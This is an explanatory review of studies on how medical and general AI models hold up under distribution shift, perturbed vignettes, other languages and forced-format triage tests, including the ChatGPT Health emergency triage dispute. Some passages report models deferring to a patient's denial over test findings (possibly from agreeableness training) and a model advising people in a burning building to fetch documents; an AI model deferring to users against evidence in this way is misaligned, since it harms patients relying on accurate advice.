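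*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) concludes that these models routinely lose substantial performance when they move between institutions. That fits most of the Chicago results for models used without adaptation, but it overstates the loss for models with locally trained classifiers. The paper also reports that nobody has systematically studied how similar the old and new patients must be before fine-tuning an existing model beats training a new one, a gap that matters to any hospital choosing between the two.

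A model can still work in a new setting without adaptation when the task stays the same. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that looks for self-harm in the notes nurses write when a patient arrives. Its developers trained the final classifier at one hospital and kept the threshold fixed. The classifier found between 80% and 85% of the self-harm cases in every test set, including those from two other hospitals and from later years, although its overall performance was lower at one of the new hospitals. Hospital policy affects whether a note describes self-harm much less than it affects whether a patient is transferred to intensive care.

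### Tissue slides that reveal their origin

Pathology foundation models learn from images of stained tissue, and classifiers use their output to identify types of tumour. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so their images differ even when the tissue is similar. If most examples of one type of cancer come from a single laboratory, a classifier can learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the cancer.

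De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen examined ten public models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). All ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from a model's representation of an image than the type of cancer was. Classifiers also tended to confuse a tumour with other tumours from the same centre. Only one model encoded biological features more strongly than the centre, and only slightly.

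*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that broad pretraining should help here because the training slides come from many laboratories. But it also cites an independent clinical benchmark in which no model was best throughout and performance still varied appreciably between sites.

*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* simulated different staining conditions with H&E, the standard pair of tissue dyes, and tested a large set of classifiers on them. The classifiers detect microsatellite instability, a tumour trait that affects the choice of treatment. Accuracy and stability across staining conditions were only weakly related, including among classifiers built on foundation models, so choosing the most accurate classifier does not ensure stability. Two foundation models, UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1, were more stable than a third, Virchow2, although earlier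 studies had reported the reverse. One classifier built on a less stable foundation model was still among the best three on both measures, so later training can make up for a weakness in the foundation model. A hospital therefore needs to test the complete classifier on its own slides rather than rely on the foundation model's reputation.

These studies mostly compare foundation models with one another, so they do not show how much performance a classifier trained from scratch for one cancer would lose under the same change of stain.

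### Prompts from other months, users and regions

A chatbot can face a distribution shift because different people start writing to it, even if the world it describes hasn't changed. Seegmiller and Preum studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between OpenAI models and users who received free access in return for letting researchers use their data. They kept 479,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and used only the opening prompt and first reply from each.

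They divided the data in three ways:

- by time, into twelve equal parts that they call months
- by user group, into eight groups according to how early people joined and how often they wrote
- by region, into nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo

Seegmiller and Preum tested 192 settings, each pairing a source of training data with a source of test prompts. The two sources differed in time period in 64 settings, in user group in 56 and in region in 72. In each setting, they trained one copy of a base model on the first source. They trained a second copy, the "oracle", on data from the same source as the test prompts, but not on the test prompts themselves. Both copies answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They did this with three base models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, for a total of 57,600 comparisons. Training each base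 model on 27 sets of shifted data produced 81 shifted models.

The headline result is a "73% average loss", meaning that the shifted model lost an average of 73% of its head-to-head comparisons with the oracle. The study did not measure accuracy, so the figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. Even two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, so the natural baseline is not zero.

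| Type of shift | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied | Share lost when ties are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Region | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

On later data, the shifted model was only a little worse than the oracle, though the gap tended to grow with the delay. The design also keeps this gap small, because the oracle for month 7 learned from months 0 to 7, which include the shifted model's whole training period.

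The results for user groups and regions are much harder to explain. They imply that a judge almost always preferred one of two small models that differed only in which 5,000 to 10,000 conversations they were trained on. The size of the shift does not explain this, because the loss rate was twice as high between user groups as over time, even though the prompts differed less between user groups. On the MAUVE scale, where 1 means that two sets of prompts have the same distribution, random samples of the data scored 0.96, prompts from different user groups 0.61 and prompts from different months 0.54. Three other measures also showed a larger shift over time than between user groups.

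Differences in the training replies cannot by themselves explain why the shifted models lost in nearly every pairing. WildChat's replies come from various OpenAI models, and Seegmiller and Preum do not report which models answered which group. If a better model had written most of the replies to some groups, training on those groups' data would have produced better models. But every group and region was paired with every other one in both directions, supplying the training data for the shifted model in one and for the oracle in the other. Better replies would therefore have helped the shifted model in one direction and hurt it in the other. Different replies may still have added noise.

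The judge, GPT-4o, is another weak point. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that LLM judges have known limitations, and they report no check against human ratings. GPT-4o had instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers, but it may not have followed them. However, a simple preference for the first answer should also have distorted the results over time, and those look reasonable.

Near-duplicates could explain part of the result. Frequent users often sent the same template with small changes, so the oracle's training data may have included prompts very similar to the test prompts. This should matter less for people who wrote rarely. Some of the regional shift was also a shift in language, since at least one prompt from Paris was in French despite the English filter.

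The study is most relevant to an organisation that fine-tunes a small model on its own users' conversations and then makes it available to other people. The three base models learned to follow instructions almost entirely from small samples, while a commercial chatbot learns from far more varied examples. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but that range is too narrow to predict how a much larger model would behave. Repeating the study with human judges and a record of which model wrote each training reply would show whether the extreme results for user groups and regions hold up.

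### Other languages

Models may do worse on medical questions in less common languages, because the web has far less text in those languages. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages on 28,800 items. GPT-4o wrote the questions in each language from pages of MedlinePlus, a US government health site with professional translations. The paper classed languages such as English, Chinese and Hindi as high-resource, Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali as mid-resource, and Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali as low-resource.

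Average scores across the tasks were highest in high-resource languages and lowest in low-resource ones, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. One task measured how similar a model's answers stayed when the text mentioned a risk factor that the question then ruled out. The similarity score fell from 0.781 in high-resource languages to 0.743 in low-resource ones for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.765 to 0.735 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.724 to 0.614 for OpenBioLLM-8B, a small model specialised in medicine. The medical models generally did worse than the large general ones, so training on medical text did not make up for their smaller size and narrower language coverage.

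In another task, models were told to say when they were unsure. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, did so in 91% of cases in mid-resource languages but only 25% in low-resource ones. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the rate fell from 91% to 84%. A small model that reliably says when it is unsure in Russian may therefore guess in Somali, where readers may have fewer other sources to check.

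Ghosh and colleagues also asked about drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training data ended, and told the models to decline if they did not know the drug. The three best models gave this safe response about 90% of the time or more at every level of language resources. Others declined far less often, the worst in fewer than a quarter of cases in high-resource languages.

The language gaps are less certain than they might seem from the number of items. GPT-4o-mini scored many of the answers, and the study scored others by text similarity, which may work less well in Hausa than in English. Native speakers checked 50 items per language. The division of languages is also debatable, since Russian is among the most common languages on the web. On several tasks the models did better in mid-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In a test for gender stereotypes, for example, Gemini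 2.5 Pro gave neutral answers 57% of the time in high-resource languages, 84% in mid-resource ones and 53% in low-resource ones.

### Missing tests and newer models

Many developers never run tests of this kind. Xian and colleagues reviewed biomedical models and found that almost a third had no robustness test, and only 5.9% had been tested on deliberately shifted data. The most common evidence of robustness, available for a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. Xian and colleagues consider this weak evidence because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. Testing a model on data from two similar hospitals, for instance, gives little indication of how it would perform at a third that works differently.

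*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of healthcare AI not limited to foundation models, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of the records it analysed.

There is even less evidence on the newest systems. Seegmiller and Preum used base models from 2024, and the most capable model in CLINIC, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) comes closest to testing current systems. In it, AI agents build medical prediction models, which are then tested on new populations. Models built by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored higher than simple baseline models on all five shifted tasks and kept about the same proportion of their original scores as the baselines did. Performance barely changed on records from a later period and on records from new hospitals. Models built by two other agents, AIDE and AI Scientist v2, kept about 8 to 9 percentage points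 less of their original scores than the baselines did. The benchmark tests the prediction models that agents build, so it doesn't show how a chatbot would perform when advising unfamiliar patients itself.

On present evidence, pretraining helps most when its data already include the new kind of case and the right answer has not changed. This was true of drawings for CLIP and, for most outcomes, of later years at Stanford. Pretraining helps much less when the answer depends on local practice, as with intensive care in Chicago, or when a language is scarce in the training data. Newer models may well have narrowed the language gap, because developers can add data and improve training. But a larger model still has no information on how many intensive-care beds are free in a particular hospital unless someone includes it in the prompt.

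## Tests on written cases, before and after small changes

Researchers can change one detail in a vignette and keep the rest the same, which they cannot do with records from a new hospital. They can also give the same vignette to physicians, and LLMs do very well in that comparison.

### Physicians' reasoning tasks

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) published the broadest such comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in *Science*. They ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models and compared the results with those of hundreds of physicians. They had posted an early version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), sixteen months before, so the results are for models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

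One experiment tested o1-preview on 143 of the difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which have been a standard test for diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of the cases and put it first for 52%. It did slightly better on cases published before its training data ended (79.8%) than on later ones (73.5%). That difference could easily be chance, but the percentages imply that there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out some help from memorised cases.

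o1-preview's lead over physicians was largest in deciding what to do next. On five vignettes about managing patients, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with their usual resources and 41% for physicians who could consult GPT-4. In 20 teaching cases, it got full marks for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for fully trained physicians, but it did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed than they did. On six cases that have never been released, and so cannot have been memorised, it scored 97% and physicians scored 74%. With so few cases, that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

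The last experiment used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The o1 model and two specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses at three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and they could rarely tell. The table gives the share of lists with the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

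| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Emergency staff mostly have to decide who needs care first and where to send each patient, and an exact diagnosis can often wait. The model also received only text, while a doctor can see and hear how distressed a patient is.

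Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, make a sharper criticism in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*. They point out that even the triage information was a clinician's write-up, so someone had already asked the patient the right questions. They cite a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut patients' histories to 20% of their full content. The share of consultations in which a model replied that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the models did not consider a wider range of diagnoses.

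Despite this criticism, the main result still holds for a doctor who wants a second opinion on a case already in the notes. The criticism matters much more for a chatbot that has to take the history itself, and models have done far worse when members of the public described the cases to them.

### General-purpose models against clinical tools

Hospitals can also choose LLM products built for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which look up medical sources before they answer. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models did better than both products. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models in June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*.

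The revised study used three tests. MedQA consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of open-ended health conversations. During peer review, the researchers added a third test of 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had typed into a GPT system during their work. The scores for the first two tests come from eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

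| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | between 89.6% and 97.4% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | between 89.6% and 97.4% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

In the published peer review reports, one reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the first version of the paper. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general-purpose models may have seen the questions in training. HealthBench is OpenAI's own benchmark, and an OpenAI model graded the answers to it. Another OpenAI model came first. The researchers also typed the questions into the clinical tools' web pages by hand but queried the general-purpose models through a programming interface, and this difference can change the length and style of answers.

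In response, the researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added the clinicians' questions. Twelve physicians rated the answers to those questions, three per answer, without knowing which system had produced them. All twelve rated the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. The same reviewer thought these ratings should be the study's main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement.

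The new questions were not public, so contamination cannot explain that result. But they are a biased sample, because clinicians had already chosen to put them to a general-purpose chatbot. Style probably affected the ratings too. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi said that such ratings favour general-purpose models because they are more fluent. OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity. No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others, so the physicians' preference does not show that the general-purpose models were safer.

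OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the article and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. In September 2026, a new OpenEvidence model answered every MedQA question correctly, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). With scores this high, MedQA now does little to distinguish the best systems.

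### Counting serious errors

An average score gives little idea of how often a system makes a dangerous mistake. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to count such mistakes. Its 100 cases come from messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take (4,249 across all cases), and three physicians rated how much each would help or harm the patient. An error counts as severe only if all three rated it so. Severe errors can be errors of commission (recommending something harmful) or omission (leaving out something necessary).

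In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving it more slowly, after preventive medication.

The newest version of the study covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

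These percentages are based on the assumption that a doctor would carry out the advice exactly as written and add nothing, so they are not rates of injury. The automatic grader was also strict, and often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Even so, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The large gap between the best and worst systems is also hard to explain by strict grading, because it applied to all of them.

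In this test, the clinical tools beat the general-purpose models, the reverse of the *Nature Medicine* result. Differences in scoring may be part of the reason. NOHARM penalises omissions heavily, and the general-purpose models improved when the prompt asked for a complete plan, though as a group the clinical tools stayed ahead. How the products were accessed may also matter. When Wu and colleagues typed cases into clinical products by hand, the scores were lower than through a programming interface in every instance where they could compare the two. The testing dates differed, but the lower scores support the reviewer's complaint about the other study. A hospital should therefore not assume that either kind of product is better in general.

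Repeated testing can also expose rare errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total.

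The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It passed many more because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. When such a model gets a question wrong, asking it again will often produce the same wrong answer.

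Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. Individual human raters correctly answered the original question from each family 90.8% of the time, but nobody tested them on 16 answers in a row. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models passed 83% to 97% of families.

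A score of 98% can still mean many errors. A system that answers 1,000 patient messages a day with 98% accuracy makes about 20 errors a day, or 7,300 a year. If one error in ten is serious, two a day are serious. A small clinic with 50 messages a day would see one error a day on average, and at least one on 64% of days if errors were independent. Under the same assumption, a legal research tool with 98% accuracy would put at least one wrong citation into about a third of briefs with 20 citations. Staff who were right 97% of the time would make 30 errors in the same 1,000 patient messages. It also matters whether the errors are spread out, because if they all concern one type of symptom, the patients who have it may get bad advice every time.

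### The logic of a perturbation test

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a test case that should not change the right answer. The researcher gives the model a case, makes the change and gives it the case again. If the problem has one right answer and the model gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. The researcher does not need to know which, so the test works even where experts have not agreed on an answer key.

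A stable answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, because a model can be wrong in the same way both times. The researcher must also separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation, since many models give different answers to an identical prompt. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of every NOHARM case, for example by adding to the patient's medical history, and specialists confirmed that none of the changes affected the right advice. Every model did worse, but the published comparison tracks each model's worst score as variants are added, and that score can fall by chance alone and can never rise. The clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general-purpose models, which is more informative than the overall drop.

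A perturbation test also cannot show how often such inputs occur in use. For that, someone has to look at real messages or records.

### Missing images and reordered answers

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *The Illusion of Readiness* on multiple-choice questions that pair a short vignette with a medical image. They first removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, so most of the *JAMA* questions do little to test whether a model can read an image.

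They then picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on these questions.

| Version of the question | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

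Without the image, GPT-5 should have scored 20%, but it scored nearly twice that. It must have been using clues in the options or remembering questions from its training data. The last row supports this, because the advantage disappeared once the familiar wrong options were removed.

Reordering the answer options had a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests with its phrase "flip answers under trivial prompt changes". Without the image, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly after the reordering. With the image, it answered eight more correctly, and no model's accuracy fell by much. Individual answers may still have changed in both directions and cancelled out, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the order of the options distorts a model's score when the image is included.

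GPT-4o scored just 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, and the scoring gave no credit for abstaining.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a different option, which should change the answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and most of the other models had similar drops. The models may rely more on learned associations than on what the image shows, but some of the new images may have been harder to read.

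### Contradictions and irrelevant details

Patients' accounts of their symptoms differ from the descriptions in exam questions. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 cases, each in a clean version and a messier one. The messier versions used six kinds of change, with 40 cases for each. The changes included redundant detail, emotional language, events out of order and a patient who contradicts the medical findings.

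Some of these changes did little harm. Each of the four large models reversed only about 5% of its correct answers about which problem was most urgent. Redundant detail barely affected how much relevant information GPT-5 picked out.

Contradictions had more effect. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient denied drinking. GPT-5 made the right diagnosis from the clean version and dropped it when the denial was added. It reversed 27% of its correct answers in this part of the test, compared with 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek. These percentages are based on few cases, since GPT-5 reversed 9 of about 33 correct answers and DeepSeek reversed 2 of about 34. Shen and colleagues suggest that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients, but they did not test this.

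An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also reversed 27% of its correct answers. A version of the same model trained further on medical text reversed 50%, or 14 of 28, so in this case medical fine-tuning made the model easier to mislead. A compressed Qwen model reversed only about 5%, but it picked out far less of the relevant information when the text was messy. A low reversal rate is therefore reassuring only if the model also does the task well.

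How much GPT-5's 27% matters in practice depends on how often such inputs occur. If patients contradict their test results in 2% of consultations, a model with this weakness would lose about 0.5% of the answers it would otherwise get right, rising to about 5.5% if they do so in 20% of consultations. Shen and colleagues did not measure how common such contradictions are.

Irrelevant facts can also influence a model. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need hospital admission. They invented 50 patients and described each with 15 relevant facts, then added irrelevant ones, such as eye colour, a liking for chocolate and recycling habits, five at a time up to 50. They used four styles of prompt and repeated each test five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

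The study measured how far each patient's average score moved from its starting value. Some movement would happen by chance, so what matters is whether it grows as irrelevant facts are added. It grew under all four prompt styles for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 and two for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though one of the Claude results (p = 0.012) misses the study's corrected significance threshold of about 0.004. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable growth under most prompts, although the paper's summary reports an effect in all models. A statistically significant change can also be too small to matter. A clinic needs to know how many patients would cross its cutoff for admission, which depends on where it sets that cutoff.

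### Anchoring on the first complaint

In an emergency department, information arrives bit by bit. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested how six models handle this when assigning an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, with larger disagreements lowering the score more.

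Given a complete, structured record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers then turned the same 425 records into simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked the models for a level at five points in each. Every model scored lower at every point than it had with the complete record. Scores levelled off after the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, and sometimes fell as the conversation went on. The pattern was the same in fifty conversations that emergency clinicians wrote.

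The models' answers depended mainly on the first four turns of the conversation. Deleting those turns changed the agreement score by 0.02 to 0.21, and the effect lasted to the end of the conversation. Deleting later turns changed almost nothing. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked to, so they had not missed the information. But the four open-weight models gave less and less probability to the correct level as they saw more of the conversation. The average change corresponds to a two- to sixfold fall. Turning on step-by-step reasoning helped one small model slightly and did not help the larger ones.

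In a further test on 50 of the simulated conversations, the models and three emergency clinicians could choose when to decide. The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215.

The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, since studies of real emergency departments find that nurses often assign the wrong level. The simulated conversations may have made the urgency unusually clear, which would make the models' low scores more striking. The correct levels were also spread almost evenly from 1 to 5, unlike in a typical emergency department, so these scores do not predict performance in one. The fall in scores from record to conversation is a more reliable finding, because the underlying cases were the same. A dispute over ChatGPT Health's advice in emergencies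 is also mainly about how far the form of a test determines its result.

### Directions in a burning building

Similar problems appear outside medicine. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, tested whether models can give safe directions, running each prompt 100 times per model. In one set of tasks, the model had to draw a route across a map made of text symbols without crossing obstacles. GPT-5 succeeded every time on the easy, normal and hard maps. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded every time on the easy map but never on the normal or hard ones, so its perfect score on the easy map did not predict its failure on the others.

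In another task, a building was on fire and the model had to choose one of four directions. When the prompt described only the fire, all five models chose the emergency exit every time. The researchers then added that important thesis documents were elsewhere in the building, which should not change the answer because getting out comes first. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit in all 100 runs, GPT-4o in 98, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 67 and Llama-3-8b in 46. According to the project page for *Before We Trust Them*, 32 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's other 33 runs sent people to a professor's office to fetch the documents. The remaining run sent them to a server room that the prompt did not mention.

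The 100 runs all used the same prompt. They show convincingly that Gemini 2.5 Flash was unreliable in this scenario, but not how it would perform in other fires, or how often people ask a chatbot for directions while also worrying about their belongings. The models are old by now, but comparing the two Gemini versions is still instructive. The newer one did far better on the normal and hard maps, yet a developer who upgraded because of those scores would have made the evacuation advice worse.

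## A disputed result: ChatGPT Health and emergency triage

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers health questions and suggests how soon to see a doctor. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team based mainly at the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, began testing it on written patient cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patients needed. Other researchers then ran the cases on other models and disputed what the figure measures. One group blamed the way the test forced the chatbot to answer. Another pointed out that nobody had told the chatbot how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip to hospital.

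### Four vignettes behind the headline

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 prompts, by changing the patient's race and sex, adding another person's opinion of the symptoms, and adding an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance.

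Every prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A meant staying at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now.

Three physicians set the correct answers. They gave half of the vignettes a single correct level and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, the "edge" cases. On the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time at level B and 77% at level C, but only 35% at level A and 48% at level D. At level A, it mostly erred by advising patients to book an appointment, and it sent none of them to the emergency department.

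The 52% is 33 of 64 responses. At 16 variants per vignette, those 64 responses come from four vignettes, which cover only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin).

| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With test results | 13 of 16 |
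| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With test results | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

The last row shows an extra test that Ramaswamy and colleagues ran on 27 January, after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. The reviewer later objected that the variants had mostly not affected the answers, so "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". In the published correspondence, Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that the emergency sample is small.

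A single asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. If all six emergencies count equally, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in actual use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

The asthma result is still serious. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was slightly high, a sign that breathing may be starting to fail. ChatGPT Health mentioned this sign in an explanation, but then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

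The paper's summary also reports that the chatbot's advice shifted when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In edge cases, another person's opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. But some of those opinions were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still at a level that the physicians accepted. In the cases with a single correct answer of C or D, the supplement from Ramaswamy and colleagues gives an under-triage rate of 13.4% with such an opinion and 17.9% without it, a difference that could be chance. The opinions changed some borderline recommendations, but the test gives no evidence that they caused ChatGPT Health to miss emergencies.

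ChatGPT Health displays a banner that directs people to a suicide hotline. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt added normal test results. The later studies neither support nor contradict this finding, because they tested models without the rest of the product.

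OpenAI objected to the test's design. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes company spokesperson Brianna Bower as saying that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also argued that the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had expected the product to perform worse in real use than in their test, because people leave out symptoms that a vignette includes.

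### Forced letters and free text

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of OpenAI's objection. For the first version, from March, they ran a partial replication with 17 scenarios on five models. They used a programming interface, so they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. In one experiment, they asked each model about an asthma attack 25 times with the forced letter and 25 times without it. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

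| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Other restrictions in the original prompt, such as the word limit and the ban on clarifying questions, made little difference when the researchers added them one at a time. Across all 17 scenarios, the models were right 63.6% of the time under the original restrictions and 70.1% of the time when they replied freely to a patient-style message. The two conditions differed in background instructions and scoring as well as format. Two LLM judges converted each free-text reply into a triage level, while letter answers needed no interpretation.

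The March title gives evaluation format, "not model capability", as the cause, but some of the results do not fit that explanation. When given the original study's exact symptom-only prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for only 7 of 16 asthma prompts and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis prompts. It missed these clear emergencies mostly when the prompt included another person's opinion, recommending emergency care for 3 of the 16 prompts with one and 13 of the 16 without.

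GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern. It recommended emergency care for all 32 of the exact prompts, even when it had to choose a letter, but only 4 out of 25 times for the researchers' own asthma case. How someone described an asthma attack could therefore matter as much as whether the model had to choose a letter.

In October, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a fuller replication with all 60 original vignettes and six models. This time, free text did worse.

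| Format | Right on all vignettes | Under-triaged on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt with forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message with forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style message with free-text reply | 78.7% | 50% |

The revised paper no longer makes the general claim that free text restores performance, and its title now reads "not only model capability". These models had a low under-triage rate when given the original case description and required to answer with a letter, so the 52% figure is not a stable property of frontier LLMs. The new figures for emergencies still come from the same two scenarios.

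The 50% under-triage figure is also less alarming than it looks. Every free-text reply that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The four-letter scale has no same-day level, so the judges scored these replies as C, which allows a wait of up to 48 hours. In about 60% of them, the advice to go to the emergency department depended on something the patient had to check first, such as blood glucose. A patient with ketoacidosis who has no glucose meter might say so and get more urgent advice in the next message, but the test ended after the first reply.

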